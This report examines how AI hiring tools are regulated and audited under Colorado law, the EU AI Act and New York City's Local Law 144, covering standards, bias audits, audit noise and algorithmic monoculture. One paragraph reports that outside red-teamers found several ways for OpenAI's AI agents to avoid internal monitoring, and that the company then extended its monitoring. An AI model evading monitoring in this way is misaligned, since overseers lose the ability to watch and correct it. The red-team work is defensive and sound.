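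In Colorado, job applicants can be left without full information about an AI hiring system even if every company involved follows the law. Colorado law lets developers withhold trade secrets if they tell the deployer that they have done so. The deployer has to give applicants only those details of the system and its data that it has received from the developer. A company that supplies a component, such as a general-purpose LLM, may not count as a developer if it does not know that someone has built its product into a hiring tool.

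Colorado is clearer about who pays. In a discrimination case under state law, the court divides fault between the developer and the deployer of the AI system. A contract cannot make the deployer cover the developer's share, as long as the deployer used the system as intended. Both therefore have a reason to test the system.

A consultant who helps organisations prepare for the AI Act wrote for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that many deployers read the provider's duties and treat compliance as the vendor's job. This is only one practitioner's experience, but it resembles what the ICO found among UK employers. An employer in Berlin that makes this mistake could buy a fully compliant tool and still break the law by assigning an untrained manager to oversee it.

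## How compliance is checked

The EU AI Act requires a hiring tool to perform consistently, but an engineer cannot test for that without a definition of consistency, a method of measuring it and a pass mark. Someone has to choose all three and keep the test results available for an authority to inspect. In the EU, the provider of a hiring tool makes most of these choices and checks its own compliance. New York City requires an outside auditor, but each employer decides whether the requirement applies to it.

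### From a legal duty to a test

The table follows one duty, consistent performance, through the steps that a provider of the CV tool might take. The figures are invented.

| Step | Example |
|---|---|
| Law | Article 15 of the AI Act requires consistent performance |
| Technical standard | A definition of consistency and a way to measure it |
| Test | The provider runs 500 CVs through the tool five times each |
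| Threshold | At least 95% of the CVs must get the same decision every time |
| Evidence file | The provider records the CVs, settings, model version and results |
| Sign-off | The provider declares in writing that the tool meets the law |

Suppose 470 of the 500 CVs get the same decision in all five runs. That is 94%, so the tool fails. The provider could improve the tool, or it could lower the threshold to 90% and pass the same tool. The Act makes it harder to lower the threshold by requiring providers to set their measures and thresholds before they test, but a provider that expects a poor result can still set a low threshold at the start. A standard with a fixed threshold would prevent this, though a single figure might be too strict for some uses and too lax for others.

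A test can also cover only part of the duty. Running the same CV five times would not show whether rewording it changes the result, so the evidence file could be complete and accurate even if the tool treated equivalent applicants differently.

### EU conformity assessment

Conformity assessment is the procedure by which a provider shows, before sale, that a high-risk system meets the legal requirements. The European Commission's *Article 43* sets out three routes:

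- For hiring, credit scoring, education and most other listed uses, the provider assesses itself.
- For biometric systems, such as face recognition, the provider may assess itself only if it has fully applied the official standards or equivalent specifications. Otherwise it needs a notified body, an outside organisation that a national authority has approved for this work.
- For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, the provider follows the procedure that already applies to the product, which may involve a notified body.

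Self-assessment is therefore enough for the CV tool, even where no official standard exists. *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control* contains the first three of these steps, and the last comes from elsewhere in the Act:

1. The provider checks that its quality management system, the set of procedures by which it designs, tests and monitors its products, complies with Article 17.
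2. It examines the tool's technical documentation to assess whether the tool meets the requirements for high-risk systems.
3. It checks that the way it designed and developed the tool, and its plan for monitoring the tool in use, match the documentation.
4. It signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE marking, the same mark that appears on toys and electrical goods. In software, the marking appears in the user interface, according to Standard Intelligence's *Harmonised standards*.

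None of the self-assessment steps requires a new test. The duty to test comes from other articles, so the self-assessment is only as good as the tests already in the file. External assessment also relies heavily on documents. Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, a notified body examines the quality management system and the technical documentation, then monitors the management system. But it can also demand further tests or run its own, and it has less reason than the provider to overlook a bad result.

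The case for self-assessment is that the provider knows its system best and that there may be too few notified bodies to examine every hiring tool. The Commission can later extend assessment by notified bodies to hiring tools, but it must first consider how well self-assessment has prevented harm and whether those bodies have the capacity.

A provider must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification. If a system keeps learning in use, changes that the provider planned and documented in the first assessment do not count as substantial. Replacing the LLM behind the CV tool could well count, because it could change the scores of all applicants.

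### The state of the standards

A harmonised standard is a European standard that the Commission has requested, reviewed and listed in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a provider following it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Following the standard is voluntary, but a provider that uses another method has to justify it.

The European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, for the standards for high-risk AI systems in May 2023. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025. To save time, they decided to let a draft skip the final vote if national members had already supported it in consultation. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this an exceptional and temporary measure. Comments from that consultation would have to wait for the next version, so the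 first version may contain faults that reviewers have already pointed out.

By late October 2026, EN 18286, on quality management, was the only one of these standards that gave a presumption of conformity. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a clearer route to showing compliance with Article 17. The others were still drafts.

| Subject | Progress |
|---|---|
| Quality management (EN 18286) | Adopted 12 July 2026; in the Official Journal from 14 October 2026 |
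| Risk management (prEN 18228) | Draft sent for consultation in May 2026 |
| Cybersecurity (prEN 18282) | In consultation since May 2026; publication planned for January 2027 |
| Logging (prEN 18229-1) | In consultation since May 2026; publication planned for May 2027 |

The dates come from Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026), CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), and iTeh Standards' catalogue entries for *prEN 18282* and *prEN 18229-1*. EN 18286 took about three months to go from adoption to the Official Journal. If the logging standard appears on time and takes as long to reach the Official Journal, providers of hiring tools will have about three months to apply it before their duties begin in December 2027.

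The delay affects providers unequally. A maker of face-recognition software cannot assess itself until the standards or equivalent specifications exist. The provider of the CV tool can assess itself now, but it has to decide what "appropriate" accuracy means and risks an authority disagreeing later.

A non-governmental organisation complained that the private bodies writing the standards were deciding matters with far-reaching effects, and that the Commission had not done enough to make the process open and inclusive. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), a decision of 25 November, found no maladministration, partly because the Commission reviews the substance of each standard before approving it. The Ombudsman still urged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparency.

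### What ISO/IEC 42001 certification shows

Many companies advertise a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard on how an organisation manages AI. Before awarding one, a certification body checks whether the organisation has policies, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks, audits itself and corrects problems. The certificate covers the organisation's management within a stated scope, not the behaviour of any particular system.

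A company with this certificate could therefore sell a CV tool with a selection-rate ratio of 0.70. Its managers might have followed their procedures by measuring the gap, recording it, judging it acceptable and scheduling a review. The certificate still has some value to an employer, because a provider with working procedures is more likely to know which model version it is selling and to have test results on file. The employer should ask for those results and check that the certificate covers the team that makes the tool.

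EN 18286 gives a presumption of conformity with the AI Act, but only for the duties it covers, and ISO/IEC 42001 gives none. Both are management standards, so a provider that follows EN 18286 still has to show by other means that the tool's data is representative and its decisions are accurate enough.

### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's law on hiring tools, in force since 2023, relies on outside auditors and public disclosure. *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, sets out the main rule. An employer may not use such a tool unless it has been audited for bias within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates have received certain notices.

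The auditor must be independent and must report selection-rate ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity. According to DCI Consulting's *NYC Local Law 144*, the notice must state that the employer uses a tool, which qualifications and characteristics the tool evaluates, and what data it uses. The notice must also explain how to request an alternative process or an accommodation. Fines are at most $1,500 per violation, but violations can accumulate daily.

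Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that published a ratio of 0.50 would comply, though it might face a claim under discrimination law. If a tool produces scores, the city's rules require the auditor to compare the share of each group that scores above the median, even if the employer sets its cut-off elsewhere. The calculation can therefore miss a gap between groups at the employer's cut-off.

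| | Group A | Group B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the median score | 315 of 600 (52.5%) | 185 of 400 (46.3%) | 0.88 |
| Above the employer's cut-off | 180 of 600 (30%) | 84 of 400 (21%) | 0.70 |

The employer could truthfully publish a ratio of 0.88 even though the ratio for its actual interviews was 0.70. The gap is wider at the cut-off because few members of group B have very high scores.

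Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), who work at an audit firm, analysed audits conducted under the law while building software to produce them. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, they identify problems with the data, the metrics and the range of groups covered. The required calculations leave out age and disability, for example, although both are at issue in the Workday lawsuit. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) adds that the city's rules leave many decisions to the auditor, including how to gain access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Two auditors could therefore reach different results for the same tool.

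### Missing audits

Few employers have published the required documents. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a count of nineteen audits in the first six months. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students check 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 (4.6%) and notices from 13 (3.3%).

The share of employers that broke the law may be lower than 95%, because an employer needs an audit only if its tool meets three conditions. The tool must use machine learning, statistics or similar techniques, help screen people for a job or promotion, and "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under the city's rules, a tool meets the last condition only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it override other conclusions.

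An employer that interviews everyone above the CV tool's cut-off would need an audit, but one whose managers read every CV and treat the score as one minor factor would not, nor would one that uses no tool. If none of the three publishes an audit, an outsider can't tell them apart, a problem Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". Of the 373 employers without a published audit, anywhere from none to all could in principle be in breach.

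Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been that even-handed, but employers with worse results had a reason to decide that the law did not cover them, so the published audits are poor evidence about hiring tools in general. The EU handles a similar choice better in one respect, because a provider claiming an exemption must document its reasons, and an inspector can check them.

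The city has rarely found breaches itself. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff found 17 potential cases at the same companies, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). These cases were only potential because a missing document might have a lawful explanation.

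The Comptroller's December 2025 report called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the department handled complaints, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). A press release reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025) says that the department had particular trouble spotting breaches when employers disclosed nothing. Complaints cannot reveal these breaches, because applicants who never learn that a tool screened them have no reason to complain. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the department agreed to adopt most of the recommendations.

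### Scoring models against the AI Act

Researchers have tried to turn the AI Act into automatic tests for LLMs. *COMPL-AI Framework* (2024) translated the Act's text and the broad principles behind it, such as robustness, transparency and fairness, into technical requirements and chose existing benchmarks for each. One robustness benchmark checks whether a model still answers correctly after a small edit to a question changes the right answer. A benchmark for resilience to attack checks whether a model follows simple rules while a user tries to make it break them.

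*AI Benchmarks and Datasets for LLM Evaluation* (2024) reports that none of 12 leading models fully met the requirements when tested on about 27 benchmarks. Their weaknesses were mainly in robustness, safety, diversity and fairness. These models are now old, so the results are poor evidence about current ones.

Some duties could not be tested. The suite has no technical requirement for human agency, because whether a person can oversee a system depends on the organisation around it. Other duties concern facts that only the developer knows, such as what is in the training data. The researchers note that developers might show better compliance if they gave regulators information they now keep private. They also found serious shortcomings in the benchmarks.

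Even a high COMPL-AI score would not establish that the CV tool complies with the Act, because the Act's high-risk duties apply to the system for its intended use. COMPL-AI tests a general-purpose model without the provider's fine-tuning or the employer's instructions, so its scores are more useful for choosing a model to build on.

*AIReg-Bench* (Marino and colleagues, 2025) tests how well an LLM reproduces legal experts' verdicts in a later step, reading the evidence file. It contains 120 LLM-written extracts from the technical documentation of fictional AI systems, and the experts marked which ones showed breaches of the Act. An LLM that reads files this way could help an authority with a backlog, but it would judge the provider's description and could not tell whether the description was true.

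### How much auditors can see

An auditor can find many problems with access only to a system's outputs. Outputs are enough to calculate selection-rate ratios and run counterfactual tests, and Buolamwini and Gebru found large errors in commercial face classification without seeing any company's code. But outputs alone may not reveal the cause of a problem, or a bias that appears only in cases the auditor did not try.

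Internal access can include the model's parameters, its training data, its logs and the company's own test results. Tripathy and Buckmann's study of hidden racial bias depended on internal access. Under the AI Act, authorities can demand a provider's documentation and datasets, and in some circumstances its source code. A private auditor sees only what the contract allows or the company chooses to share.

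In late 2026, two leading AI developers let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six METR staff had received access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with a defined scope.

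| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within an agreed scope |
| Publication | No company veto | Assessors publish independently |
| Company's limits | Can require narrow redactions | Can redact confidential information and request delays |

Redactions can weaken an outside assessment even when the company has no veto. In November 2026 METR published an assessment of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Readers had to rely on METR's judgement for much of the conclusion. Evaluators who depend on a company's continued permission may also hesitate to criticise it, although METR did report the redactions.

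These arrangements apply to the developers of the most capable models and mainly address the risks of those models. They do not give anyone access to the company that sells a CV tool or to the employer that sets the cut-off.

### What compliance costs

Official estimates of the AI Act's costs differ widely. The Commission's 2021 Impact Assessment put the cost of meeting the requirements at about €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. The Commission also expected users to spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) cites a Commission estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 each for certain high-risk systems. A supporting study for the Impact Assessment, led by the think tank CEPS, estimated that a new quality management system would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up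 and about €71,400 a year to maintain.

Much of the variation comes from what each estimate counts, including whether it covers outside assessment and the deployer's costs. A quality management system is largely a cost per company, so a provider with twenty high-risk products could spread the set-up cost across them, at €9,650 to €16,500 each, while a provider with one product would bear all of it. A company that already tests and documents its products carefully has less new work to do.

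Small providers therefore have the most reason to complain. The amended Act simplifies their documentation and lets them meet the quality management duty in proportion to their size. All these figures are forecasts, because the high-risk duties have not yet begun. The European Union has already acknowledged, in the regulation that postponed those duties, that the burden is "heavier than expected".

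### Whether the checks reduce harm

Critics of these checks argue that they mostly produce paperwork, and Local Law 144 is good evidence for this. Most employers in Wright and colleagues' sample published nothing, the city missed most of the potential breaches in its own sample, and the law doesn't require an employer to change its tool, however low the ratio. A published audit might even do harm if a ratio of 0.88 reassured applicants or managers about a tool whose real gap was much wider.

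The best evidence that publicly naming companies leads them to improve their systems comes from face classification. The three companies that Buolamwini and Gebru named later reduced their error rates for darker-skinned women. They might have done so anyway, but the two companies tested only in the follow-up still had high error rates.

Outside access to internal systems has also led to changes. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026), METR reported that two outside researchers had found several ways for OpenAI's AI agents to avoid monitoring. When the test began, the company was also not monitoring one important kind of training, but it has since extended monitoring to all such training for its most capable models. The change fixed a weakness in a safeguard, but it is not evidence that the weakness had caused harm.

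In both successful cases, outsiders looked for failures and reported specific ones the company could fix. In New York, the employer decides whether to commission an audit and pays for it, and the auditor performs a prescribed calculation. The difference suggests that a check's design matters more than whether the law requires it. But the cases are only loosely comparable, because errors in classifying faces are easier to establish than errors in choosing whom to interview.

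Wright and colleagues, like the Comptroller, studied whether employers and the city followed Local Law 144, not whether the law made hiring fairer. To measure its effect on applicants, researchers would need selection rates from before and after it took effect, including those of employers that published no audit, and comparable figures from cities without such a law.

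## How the four challenges affect one another

EU officials grouped the four challenges mainly because opacity and unpredictability make it hard to prove that an AI system breaks the law. If the four belong together, work on one should affect the others. Researchers have studied several such links. A remedy for one problem sometimes helps with another, but it can also have no effect or make the other worse.

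### Equally accurate models that disagree

Suppose the provider trains two versions of the CV tool, and each agrees with an expert panel on 90% of 1,000 applications. Each version is then wrong about 100 applications. If they are wrong about the same 100, the versions agree on every application. If they have no errors in common, they disagree on 200. The provider can't choose between them on accuracy, but the choice could decide the outcome for a fifth of the applicants.

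Marx, Calmon and Ustun measured this effect in eight sets of US criminal justice records in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019). For each set, they found the most accurate model of a simple kind that adds up weighted facts, then searched for other models of this kind with an error rate at most one percentage point higher. In records from the COMPAS dispute, one such model changed the prediction for 17% of people. For 44% of people, at least one gave a different prediction from the most accurate model. That share ranged from 4% to 53% across the eight sets.

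These figures are upper limits, because the software searched specifically for competing models whose predictions differed. When the team trained 1,100 models by an ordinary method instead, the two COMPAS figures were only 7% and 10%. A provider that tries a few versions of its tool may therefore see much less variation in predictions than is possible.

Disagreement between models can affect one group more than another. In COMPAS predictions of violent crime, the choice of model could change the result for 72.9% of African-American defendants and 37.2% of white defendants. Selecting for fairness as well as accuracy may still leave many models to choose from. Marx and colleagues found 102 models that were close to the best on both overall accuracy and equal accuracy across groups.

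This also limits what an explanation can do for a rejected applicant. The employer might truthfully say that a professional certificate would have been enough for an interview, but an equally accurate version of the tool might have selected the same applicant without one. The explanation is faithful to the model the provider chose, but that choice was arbitrary. Marx and colleagues recommend reporting disagreement between equally accurate models alongside error rates, and suggest that organisations consider giving the favourable decision to people on whom the models disagree.

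Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, studied how much a person's result depends on which records happen to be in the training data. They resampled the data at random 101 times, trained a model on each sample, and calculated how often two of the models agreed about the same person. If *a* of *n* models say yes and *b* say no,

self-consistency = 1 − 2*ab* / [*n*(*n* − 1)]

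If 21 of 101 models would invite an applicant and 80 would not, the probability that two randomly chosen models agree is 0.67. An even split gives about 0.5. For one type of model on the COMPAS data, this probability was below 0.7 for about half of the people. It was close to 0.5 for nearly a quarter, so the predictions about them were nearly as arbitrary as a coin toss.

The researchers then combined the models' predictions by vote, and withheld the prediction if self-consistency was below 0.75. In nearly every dataset, the differences in error rates between groups became small, without any special method for improving fairness. They concluded that researchers who study only a few models can mistake the quirks of one training run for a general bias. This is a good reason to distrust a fairness result from a single run. It does not show that the COMPAS scores that courts used were fair, because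 Cooper and colleagues trained their own models and compared white defendants with all others. They also assumed that the recorded outcomes were correct, so their method would not detect any bias in those records.

Withholding decisions can also leave many cases for people to decide. For one type of model, almost half of the COMPAS cases would have received no prediction. An employer that used this method might have to give hundreds of CVs to managers, and the fairness of the outcome would then depend partly on those managers.

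Chance during training can also change a fairness score even when the data stays the same. *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness* (2023) traced most of this variation in neural networks to the order of the training examples. A provider could therefore train several versions and sell the fairest. This is an inexpensive way to reduce bias, but the provider should confirm the result on new applicants, since the chosen version may have scored well on the first test by luck.

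### Noise in a bias audit

A finished tool can also give different audit results on different runs. Suppose that in a new hiring round the tool always selects 150 people from group A and 80 from group B. Another 60 people in group A and 40 in group B are so close to the cut-off that each has an even chance of passing on any run. On average, the tool selects 180 of the 600 people in group A (30%) and 100 of the 400 in group B (25%), a selection-rate ratio of 0.83. Three runs might look like this:

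| Run | Group A selected | Group B selected | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 176 (29.3%) | 102 (25.5%) | 0.87 |
| 2 | 184 (30.7%) | 96 (24.0%) | 0.78 |
| 3 | 180 (30.0%) | 102 (25.5%) | 0.85 |

About one run in seven would fall below the four-fifths guideline of 0.80. An employer could fail the audit by chance, or repeat it until the tool passed. The average of ten runs would fall below 0.80 less than once in a thousand times, so averaging removes most of this noise.

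Rerunning the system does not remove the uncertainty that comes from having only 1,000 applicants. Even with unlimited reruns, the 95% interval for the ratio would be about 0.69 to 1.01, because a different set of people might have produced a different gap. An employer that treated ten runs as 10,000 applicants would be far too confident in its estimate. And if the employer chose its interviewees from run 2, the ratio that applicants experienced was 0.78, regardless of the average across runs.

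*Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured such noise in AI agents that make medical decisions. The researchers ran one agent ten times on each of 16 invented cases, changing nothing between runs, and compared every pair of runs on six yes-or-no decisions. The decisions differed in 8.7% of comparisons. The rate was 2.2% for whether to send a patient to intensive care, but 17.9% for whether to be cautious about a controlled drug, a decision for which the agent had no criteria. Across six models, the overall rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%.

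An audit that changes the patient's race and finds different decisions in 9% of cases may therefore have found only noise. But it has not shown that the agent is fair, as Bellibatlu and colleagues prove with a short formula. For a yes-or-no decision about one person,

expected rate of changed decisions = average noise + (difference in probability)²

Suppose an applicant has a 50% chance of passing with a group A name and 40% with a group B name. Two runs with the group A name give different results 50% of the time, and two runs with the group B name do so 48% of the time, for an average of 49%. One run with each name gives different results 50% of the time. Changing the name from group A to group B lowers the applicant's chance of passing by ten percentage points but raises the rate of changed decisions by only one. An auditor should therefore also check the direction of the changes, as in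 the counterfactual test described earlier.

A poor comparison can also make noise look like bias. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentFairBench*, describe an error in their earlier draft. They had compared the spread of scores among six groups with the difference between two identical runs, found a ratio of about 2.4, and interpreted this as substantial bias. But the highest and lowest of six random scores are on average about 2.25 times as far apart as two random scores, so most of the apparent bias came from the comparison. With a corrected method, they still found a small effect in some hiring tests, in which names typical of white men scored lowest.

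The set-up of a test adds further variation. Young and Matthews found that the share of responses recommending a high opioid dose for the same reference patient ranged from 6% to 93% across models and settings. They recommend testing every configuration in use and reporting how often the same configuration gives different answers. Arcuschin and colleagues used software to rewrite the CVs for nine of their hiring tests in three different ways. The measured effects typically varied by less than one percentage point, so wording caused little of the noise in those tests. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) presents an automated hiring audit and calls for repeated trials before anyone relies on the audit's results for legal purposes.

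### When many employers use the same tool

Making the tool consistent removes noise from an audit, but it can harm some applicants if many employers use it. An applicant with a 40% chance of passing on any run has a 92% chance of at least one interview (1 − 0.6⁵) if five employers run the tool independently. If each employer instead follows the tool's most common answer, that applicant fails at all five. Other borderline applicants gain, so the total number of interviews does not necessarily fall, but every employer now rejects the same people.

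*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proved that monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, can lower the overall quality of decisions even if that algorithm is more accurate than the alternative for each employer separately.

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, devised a measure of the effect on individuals, which they call outcome homogenisation:

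homogenisation = share of people whom every employer rejects / share expected if the decisions were independent

If three employers each reject 70% of the same applicants independently, all three reject 34.3% of them (0.7³). If they all use the same tool and cut-off, all three reject 70%, about twice as many, so the measure is about 2. The researchers found that models trained on the same data generally failed the same people more often than models trained on separate samples. The effect was stronger for individuals than for racial groups, so an audit by race could miss it. Building on a shared general-purpose model had mixed effects. In one image test, models adapted from a shared model had fewer failures in common than models trained from scratch.

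*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examined about 4 million real applications to 156 employers that all used pymetrics, a company whose models assess applicants by how they play online games. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% were recommended for none, more than would be expected if the decisions were independent. By contrast, in an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies, the companies' rejections were roughly independent of one another. The two datasets cover different jobs and countries, so the comparison does not prove that the shared supplier caused the difference.

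The researchers also ran 939 applicants through 495 of the company's models. Every applicant passed at least 52 of them, but real applicants do not apply everywhere. In a more realistic simulation, an applicant needed 25 applications to bring the risk of failing them all below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) found a similar problem among ten LLMs, each from a different company. The study compared each model before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The models chose between two invented applicants for jobs in 76 occupations. After this training, they were better at selecting people with relevant skills, but the share of applicants whom all ten rejected rose from 5.6% to 17.3%. That final share ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across combinations of race, sex and age.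 These differences came mainly from a shared bias against older applicants.

Employers may therefore gain little variety by buying from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that models tend to make the same mistakes. However, some agreement between models may be justified, since good judges of CVs should often agree about who is qualified. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that the usual objections to monoculture either fail or are not decisive. Some people will miss out everywhere whenever there are more applicants than jobs. The stronger complaint is that some people miss out because of an error or bias that all the models share, which is what Bone and colleagues found for age.

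### Sensitive data and the search for bias

Missing group labels also limited the pymetrics study, in which about 60% of applicants had not stated their race. Among those who had, the ratio for Black applicants compared with white applicants was 0.90 overall, which looks acceptable. But 10.6% of the positions Bommasani and colleagues could test individually had a ratio below 0.80 and a statistically significant gap. These positions received more than a quarter of Black applicants' applications. Pooling results across employers can therefore hide bias as well as reduce noise. The researchers could test only positions with enough applicants of known race, so they probably missed some with similar gaps.

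Data protection law creates part of this difficulty. The GDPR forbids organisations to process certain kinds of sensitive data, including ethnicity, health and religion, unless an exception applies. Sex and age are not among them, so an employer in Berlin can check for bias by sex or age more easily than for bias by ethnicity.

The AI Act's exception for bias testing, now in Article 4a, originally covered only providers of high-risk systems. The European Union extended it to deployers and to other AI systems because deployers can also cause bias and systems outside the high-risk category, such as tools that score applications for public permits, can also do harm. Under the extension, the suspected bias must be likely to affect health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to illegal discrimination. The exception has been available since July 2026, so the provider of the CV tool can test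 for ethnic bias before its high-risk duties begin in December 2027.

Besides meeting the conditions described earlier, the tester must use safeguards, such as replacing names with codes, and record why other data would not work. In January 2026, EU data protection authorities urged lawmakers to allow such testing only when "strictly necessary", National Law Review reported, and the final text includes those words.

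These safeguards protect applicants from misuse of their data, but having to delete the data afterwards makes repeated testing harder. If the provider later replaces the underlying LLM, it may need to collect ethnicity data again to find out whether the gap has returned.

Removing sensitive details from CVs is not a substitute for testing. *Beyond the Name* (2026) found that models could still infer much about applicants' ethnic and cultural background from the remaining text. An employer that deletes these details may therefore deprive its auditor of information that the model can still infer. A model that can infer someone's background does not necessarily act on it, though. In the study's scoring test, any common difference between minority and Anglo candidates was below 0.13 points on a 100-point scale.

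### What output tests can and cannot show

NIST warns that opacity makes fairness hard to check, but it can still be checked. For example, the pymetrics researchers found unequal selection rates without explaining how any model worked.

Such comparisons often leave the cause of a gap unclear. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* found that Black and Hispanic applicants received the top score of 5 more often than white applicants, but that white applicants did better when scores of 4 also counted as a pass. The results at the top score were imprecise, and the researchers could not tell whether the gaps came from the model or from differences among the applicants. An employer would need more evidence to decide whether to change the tool, the cut-off or neither.

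A test can also find no difference between groups because it is too weak to detect one. In *Beyond the Name*, most models shortlisted every candidate, so their yes-or-no decisions could not have shown a difference. Even a sensitive test does not show whether there is a good job-related reason for treating people differently.

Reducing opacity makes bias easier to correct, although it does not reduce the bias by itself. An employer can remove an unfair deduction from a readable scorecard, much as doctors could remove the false effect of asthma from the pneumonia model.

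### Effects of each remedy

| Remedy | Other problem | Effect | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain decisions faithfully | Unpredictability | Leaves it | An equally accurate model could still decide differently |
| Let many models vote and withhold unclear decisions | Bias | Often helps | It averages out the quirks of single models, but not bias in the records |
| Repeat a bias audit | Bias | Helps to measure it | It separates a lasting gap from random variation |
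| Make a widely used tool consistent | Bias | Can harm | The same people may fail everywhere |
| Restrict sensitive data | Bias | Can harm | Auditors may be unable to compare groups |
| Test outputs by group | Opacity | Leaves it | A gap does not reveal its cause |
| Make the tool readable | Bias | Helps to correct it | The employer can find and remove an unfair rule |

The four challenges are linked closely enough to justify planning the work on them together, and the order of that work matters. An employer should secure lawful access to group data and measure the tool's noise before it judges a selection-rate ratio. It needs the group data to calculate the ratio and the noise measurement to tell whether a result of 0.78 points to a possible problem or is due to chance.
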